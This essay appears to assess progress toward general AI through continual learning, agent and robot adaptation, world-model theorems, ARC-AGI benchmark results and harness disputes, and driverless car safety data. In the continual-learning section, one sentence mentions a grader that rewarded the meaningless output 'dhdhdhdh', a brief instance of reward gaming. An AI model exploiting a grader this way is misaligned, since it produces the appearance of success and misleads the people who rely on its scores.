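Keeping the new weights causes a different problem, which researchers described in 1989 and now call catastrophic forgetting. Training on something new can badly damage what a network learned before, because the same weights serve both. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its prediction be

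y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, which sets its weights to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect the output for this input, so training changes only the first, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but it gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

The model could get both cases right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on both cases together pushes it towards those weights, but training on the new case alone does not. This is why developers often mix old examples into new training, a method called replay. They can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights for each new task.

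All of these help, but they have drawbacks. Replay requires keeping old data and training on it again. Protecting old weights leaves the model less freedom to learn new tasks, and giving each task its own extra weights makes it harder for one task to benefit from another. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has an interest in that claim being true, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

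Forgetting may not be the main obstacle. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent much of its effort on the wrong problems. In his reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt names two other obstacles. The first is telling whether the system did well, even when it is training hard to get a good verdict. The grader that rewarded "dhdhdhdh" failed at this. The second is sample efficiency, or how much the system learns from each attempt. People are better at both, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

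He also thinks companies may get around the second weakness, because a model can practise far more than any person and then share what it learns with every copy. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,000 times as many. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. If he is right, the weakness Patel identified is real but may not delay general AI by much.

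One *AI 2027* co-author made a related reply to the same June essay. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to speed up the research. He imagined a clumsy start, with companies training a model further every week, and eventually every day, on data from its work. Patel also expects an early, broken version before a working one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume. But there is much less published evidence on this method for language models at work than on long inputs and notes.

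### Agents and robots in unfamiliar places

Experiments in simulated worlds and with robots give a more direct view of adaptation, because the researchers know what the training left out.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team described an early success in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The agent, AdA, acted in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task might have hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch, and AdA got several attempts to discover them. The team trained AdA by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks, using a program to choose ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. They then tested it on tasks it had never seen, including 30 written by hand. AdA experimented, remembered what happened and improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

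AdA's weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it adapted through in-context learning. Reinforcement learning had trained it to explore, and it stored what it discovered in memory. This is good evidence that a trained network can do more than repeat its training. But all the tasks shared the same physics and the same kinds of rules, and nothing suggests that AdA could have learned an unrelated task, such as using a spreadsheet.

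SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent from November 2025, uses Gemini to play commercial video games from the screen image. DeepMind reported that it could follow instructions in games it had not been trained on, and in new worlds that another model generated. It could also practise a new game without human examples, with Gemini setting tasks and judging the results. DeepMind used that experience to train the next version. The company listed long tasks and a short memory among the agent's remaining weaknesses.

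Robots face a harder version of the problem, since every home has different furniture, lighting and clutter. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where wheeled robots with two arms had to do jobs such as putting dishes in a sink or making a bed. The company had about 400 hours of data from such robots, collected in around 100 homes. Nearly 98% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including different robots and images from the web.

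The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With data from about 100 places, the robots did these jobs roughly as well in a new home as a comparison model trained in that home. The robots still failed with some unfamiliar drawer handles, missed spills hidden behind their own arms, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

This result counts against step 3 of the case for a long wait, at least for tidying, because the engineers needed only enough different homes, not a new way of learning. It is weaker evidence about adaptability, because the robots did not learn anything in the new home. A robot that struggled with a handle one day would struggle with it again the next day.

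In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported a method that learns from such failures. Robots attempt a task, people step in to correct them, and a second model estimates which actions brought the task closer to completion. The company then trains the robot's model to favour those actions. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The weights change between rounds of work, much as in the clumsy start that the *AI 2027* co-author imagined.

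### What robust adaptation would require

LeCun thinks a system needs a world model to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind support part of this view.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what causes what, if its decisions have low regret across a large enough set of shifts in that environment. Regret is how far the agent's expected result falls below the best possible one. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model has to be.

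The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for taking an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and the usual chance of rain is p. An experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise makes the day dry, so the chance of rain becomes q × p. The best agent takes the umbrella only if that chance is above 0.5. If it stops taking the umbrella when q falls below 0.625, p must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8.

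An agent also has to learn about causes to cope with some changes in its conditions. Suppose a barometer usually falls before rain, and someone sets it to "storm" by hand. An agent that has only learned that low readings go with rain would take its umbrella. To do well both in the usual conditions and after this change, an agent has to treat the barometer as a sign of rain, not a cause.

The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its value, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. It also assumes that the best choice depends on those circumstances, since an agent that should always do the same thing doesn't need a model. The shifts must include changes to each relevant part of the environment. Even under these assumptions, there are exceptions for rare numerical coincidences.

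Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, remove the first condition. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goals, which can take many steps. To find out how likely an action is to have a certain result, they have the agent choose between two goals, getting that result at most k times in n attempts or getting it more than k times. A good agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice changes reveals the probability.

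If the agent reaches every goal of up to n steps at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a recovered probability p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, and an even chance of the result, this gives:

| Longest goals, in steps | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 percentage points |
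| 10,001 | 0.7 percentage points |

An agent that can reach goals that take many steps therefore needs an accurate model of its environment, but one that only looks one step ahead may not need a model at all. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other.

Language models work under very different conditions from those the theorems assume. They see only part of a situation, and the rules can change, as they did in the database test. The theorems also require good performance on every shift or goal in a large set, while real tests sample only a few. A system could pass most of those tests with an accurate model of some things and no model of others, as people do.

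The theorems also do not rule out learning a world model by predicting words. They establish what a robust agent must have learned, regardless of how, and the world model may be spread through the network rather than stored in an identifiable part. LeCun may therefore be right that general AI needs a world model but wrong that language models can't acquire one.

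## What tests of adapting to unfamiliar tasks show

François Chollet designed the best-known test of adaptation to go with his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Such a test needs tasks that nobody has practised and for which knowledge is little help. He published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and two harder ones followed in March 2025 and March 2026. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, now runs all three.

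### The puzzles of the first two versions

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, yellow fills the closed outlines and the others stay empty. Anyone who understands inside and outside can see the rule after two or three examples.

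Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule or rules, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Version 2 has the same format as version 1 but combines several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle.

Scores on version 1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to Vahdati and colleagues, even though companies had made their language models vastly larger. Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test. Some trained briefly on the examples, as the ARChitects did, and others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Language models that answer without such reasoning still did badly on version 1 in March 2026.

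Version 2 fell faster. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, along with 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. (Competition entries have to run on far less computing power, so the two scores on version 2 are not strictly comparable.)

This history partly supports the case for a long wait. For five years, more data and bigger models did not close the gap, and progress needed a new method. But that method arrived, and scores on version 2 of the test then reached 90% within 16 months of its launch.

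ARC Prize doubts that these high scores mean what they would have meant in 2019. The private test puzzles are similar to the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few of the private puzzles would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as in ARC's colour code. Its training data must have contained a good deal about ARC, though this doesn't establish how much that data helped, or whether Google intended it to.

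### Games without instructions

Version 3 consists of 135 small computer games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the format changed in order to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reactions are no advantage. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

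A game called cd82 shows a pattern in the top left corner. One key turns a bucket and another dips it to apply paint. The player has to discover what the keys do, realise that the pattern is the target, and reproduce it by turning the bucket the right way before each dip. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize scores how efficiently an AI learns each game by counting its actions. Only moves in the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, then

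level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

In the paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100. The ratio is one tenth, and its square is 1%. Squaring makes trial and error expensive, since an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% and not 50%. Later levels also count for more. Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels like this:

| Level | Person's actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
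|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1/15 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0 |

An AI can finish four levels out of five on ARC-AGI-3 and score only about 34%, so the score is not the share of games it has won. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto mistakenly took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten.

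ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco to find out how many actions people need. They tried an average of about nine games in a 90-minute session. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and at most 30 minutes, and earned an extra $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but in at least one game that made the score depend too much on a lucky early choice.

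ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each one. Individual players did much worse. In the results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of the 14 people who tried one game, bp35, finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. Alberto's statement that people reliably score over 90% is hard to reconcile with these figures. People achieve a perfect score only collectively, which is also how they cover the range of human tasks expected of general AI.

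### How the early models failed

The best scores with ARC Prize's own harness rose slowly at first:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first row uses the median baseline. Under the original scoring rule, the best result at launch was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

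For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning to find out why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the task cd82, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

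The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand and flooding, and another game as Breakout. It then wasted moves testing rules from the wrong games. The coding agents Karpathy used for nanochat had similarly relied too heavily on familiar code.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, the player controls two characters and clicks to switch between them. Opus treated a click as teleporting the character. This wrong theory happened to work on level 1, which Opus finished in 37 actions. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

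ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to adopt one wrong theory early and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI later found that the test harness had caused some of this confusion. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI examined its games and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

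The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history when the total exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold about 42 pictures. In a long game, the model would lose the record of the early levels, which teach the controls.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other compacts the history when it gets too long instead of dropping the oldest part. Without any change to the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

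Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he had no objection to general settings available to every customer, provided developers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when OpenAI released it on 3 September. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for keeping the reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

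| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With its memory intact, Astra needed hardly any extra reasoning, and its worst run scored 34 points higher than its best run on the Standard harness. Oddly, low effort did worse than none on the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does part of its reasoning privately and loses that part.

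OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test with 99.9%. Many reports compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. The like-for-like comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. TNW also objects that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model.

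Before the launch, ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. The model's score on a variant of one game rose from zero to 97.1%, but on another it stayed at zero. ARC Prize concluded that a carefully designed harness can contribute human intelligence that the model lacks, and that this help doesn't carry over to new games. According to TNW, Opus 5 has since cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Nvidia's results among those that developers measured themselves on the public games, without independent checks.

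The Provider Adapter is a different kind of help because it contains nothing about the games. TNW reports that it uses documented features available to any OpenAI customer, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also lists a provider adapter for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rival companies can't run their models on OpenAI's features, but they can offer their own.

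The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison between AI and people than the Standard harness does, because the test's human players also kept their memories. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the adapter to a person remembering what they have just tried. If ARC Prize had wiped its human testers' thoughts after every move, nobody would have accepted the result as a measure of how people learn. The Standard harness is still better for comparing different companies' models.

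ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement, but it is stricter than the one people have to meet. Even Astra's score of 62.7% on the private games may be better than an ordinary person would do. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

This memory is short-term, however. People who finished a game took a median of eight minutes. Astra did all its learning within a game, with its weights unchanged. The test doesn't measure whether playing one game makes a system better at the next. Patel complained that a model couldn't improve over months in a job as his editors had, and a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that one could.

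### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected an AI to need far more exploration than a person even when it won. It now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

This is some of the best evidence against the view that AI always needs more experience than people to learn something new. But the score includes only the experience a player gets during the game. Chollet's definition divides skill by both prior knowledge and experience, while the scoring formula has no term for prior knowledge. The designers tried to compensate by using only basic ideas that every player already has, such as objects and gravity. A model trained on thousands of similar games would have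 another advantage that the score doesn't account for.

A system that needs few actions can also be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to match the brain's power use for a whole session would cost 0.6 cents. Entries in its current competition face a much tighter limit. They have to play the hidden games offline, on a single graphics processor, in nine hours.

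Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It wrote down where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next, in a compact notation it made up as it went along. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several moving parts, the position of the button that controlled each one, and the order in which to extend or shorten them. Opus 5 had begun to do something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

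In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Opus 4.7 had needed a check like this in ka59, when it went on to level 2 with a wrong theory about clicking. The human testers had no programming tools, so ARC Prize doesn't compare these results with theirs.

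These are world models by the definition given earlier, since Astra used them to predict how the game would respond to its actions. They are evidence against LeCun's view that systems built on language models can't acquire world models. LeCun could reply that a game with fixed rules and a few thousand coloured cells is more like code, where he accepts that next-word prediction works, than like a kitchen.

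Marcus has argued for explicit, symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build them. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### How far the results extend beyond the games

ARC Prize does not call Astra general AI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its games cover much less than that. They are small and respond the same way every time, and each has a definite goal. In ordinary work, people often have to decide what the goal should be and act on information that turns out to be wrong.

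In Chollet's terms, Astra has shown broad generalisation, which means coping with surprises within one area of activity. General AI would need to cope with them across very different areas. A system that has mastered unfamiliar puzzle games may still learn slowly in a law firm or on a building site, and ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether it would.

Some evidence also suggests that improvement on these games may not carry over fully even to other puzzle games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. When the researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common but hidden rules, it stated the rules before making a move. But in a game that combined rules in a less familiar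 way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says one would expect this from training on the genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic did.

ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games different from the public ones. Its designers also checked that no short program could solve two games, since that would suggest the games were too alike. These precautions stop a model from memorising solutions, but they are less effective against a model that has practised exploring coloured grids to discover their rules.

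The low scores at launch may have been misleading too. People see a coloured picture, but a model receives it as text, with one symbol for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 did well in some games with the Duke harness, which used the same text format. But that harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, which could have helped it recognise shapes as well as remember moves. If perception was the main obstacle, the early scores exaggerated how badly models adapt to new rules, and part of the later improvement came from reading the grid better.

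ARC scores are also hard to interpret because ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for AI. A new version will therefore start with low scores however capable the models are, so those scores are a poor guide to how far away general AI is. How quickly scores rise is more informative. Scores on version 1 stayed below 20% for about five years, while scores on version 2 reached 90% in 16 months and scores on version 3 reached 99.9% in under six months with the Provider Adapter. This favours the shorter forecasts, but the evidence is weaker because companies have also become better at preparing models for this kind of test. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

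Chollet's views are easy to misdate. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted his remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to language models. Chollet said this on a podcast in 2024, before models could solve most of his first puzzles. Afifi-Sabet adds that no language model has come close to passing the ARC tests, which was no longer true by October 2026.

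Chollet's position in the spring of 2026 was more specific. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, says that reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check their answers, but that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major new ideas are "still well outside our reach". Neither statement gives a date for general AI, and Chollet made both before Astra's results.

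## What driverless cars can and cannot do after decades of work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, and a bad move loses the player only points. On a public road, a burst pipe or a row of traffic cones can make an action dangerous even if it was correct the day before. For about 40 years, engineers have worked on cars that can cope with such changes, and step 4 of the case for a long wait depends on how much progress they have made.

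### From test vans to paid rides

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn. Eight years later, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals. Doing without people altogether was much harder. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, but the best entry covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005.

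Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and its car passed a state driving test in Nevada in 2012, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that Google's cars drove 2.1 million miles and had 14 crashes in the four years to August 2016, always with an engineer in the car. Nine were rear-end collisions that happened while the Google car was standing still.

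The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with employees at the wheel, and opened a service there without drivers in October 2020. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports that Waymo's cars drove only 65,000 miles without a driver between January 2019 and September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 alone. They reached a million driverless miles in early 2023. Waymo (2023) said that two of the collisions up to that point were serious enough for a human driver to report to the police.

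Company leaders had expected faster progress:

| Who | When | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years | In 2017 selected families in Phoenix got rides, with staff at the wheel |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16 | In 2020 the driverless service covered part of one metropolitan area |
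| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ford would have cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's prediction was off by about three years for people in one part of the Phoenix area, and by much more for nearly everyone else. The million cars Musk predicted would be about 250 times the current fleet of Waymo, the largest American operator. Urmson later gave the estimate of 30 to 50 years that Brooks relied on.

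Several companies gave up. *Preface to the Special Issue*, an introduction to research on driver monitoring, recounts that in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area while its backup driver watched television on her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, which is normally the right thing to do after a collision, but not with someone under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

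### The operational design domain

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, one level below a Level 5 car that can drive anywhere. They can drive without human supervision only within their operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and road types where the company lets them drive. A company might begin with 50 square miles of a sunny city in dry weather, then add rain, an airport or faster roads as its tests succeed. If conditions fall outside the domain during a trip, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

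These limits come largely from the cars' reliance on maps. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge says the cars rely on detailed maps as well as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The map gives a car the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights before it arrives, so the sensors mainly have to detect whatever moves or has changed. Waymo can also close a road to its whole fleet by editing the map. But the company must map an area before it can offer rides there, and the map can be wrong after a road crew moves the lanes.

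When a car can't interpret a situation, it contacts a remote worker, who explains what is going on. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles. The count may include situations the cars could have handled alone, but the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

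Remote help is less useful at high speed because, as Hawkins points out, delay becomes a serious problem at 70 miles an hour. A car covers about 31 metres a second at that speed, so it travels nearly 100 metres while waiting three seconds for an answer.

Weather limits are harder to see from outside, because a company can impose them hour by hour. Waymo's crash statistics come from five areas with little or no snow. In September 2026 it also opened in Denver, where the winter will show how much snow Waymo lets its cars drive in.

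A company can therefore reduce its crashes by making its cars drive better or by keeping them out of conditions they handle badly. Both are sensible ways to run a taxi service. But if a company keeps its cars off icy roads, its safety record doesn't show how they would drive on ice.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and provides more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, passes on Bloomberg's breakdown from 1 September. (The four million is Herger's own extrapolation, and nearly twice what half a million a week comes to.)

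| Region | Cars | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Eight other regions, each | a few dozen to just over 100 | about 50 to 60 |

The areas add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of the land in the United States. But they include parts of several of the country's largest cities, so a much larger share of Americans live in them.

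Waymo's weekly rides grew very fast at first, but growth has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reported that they had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested they could reach a million by early 2026 if the trend continued. In October 2026 they were a little over 500,000.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. That is about 357,000 a week, or roughly 70% of Waymo's rides nationwide. But rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter because July and August were weak, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger. One possible reason Hubbard gives, among several, is that the fleet is growing faster than demand. In August the state allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, though rides aren't necessarily available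 in all of them.

Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported in October that Waymo wants to expand to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The company is also testing in London and Tokyo.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's. It began offering rides in Austin in 2025 and has since launched its Cybercab there, a two-seater without a steering wheel. US regulators opened an investigation one day after the launch, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service with purpose-built vehicles. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025, about as many as Waymo had reached that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi too.

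### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its own crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, even for light contact. The human crash rate comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

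| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. A count of three is uncertain, but even nine would be a large improvement. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag figures involve no adjustment and show an 82% reduction.

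The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They were in seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its cars can do little to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting them from behind.

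Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The later figures are 93% and 96%, over almost five times the distance. The cars therefore kept their advantage as the service grew, although most of the additional miles were in cities where they already operated.

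Outside researchers have found some support for these results. The Drive reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes per mile, but it considers the limits of the available data the more important finding. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids estimating mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The paper's results agree with Waymo's, but this method can't show whether the total is lower.

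The comparison has several limits:

- It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a reliable result.
- It has no separate figure for deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three over this distance.
- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers as well, but nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover.
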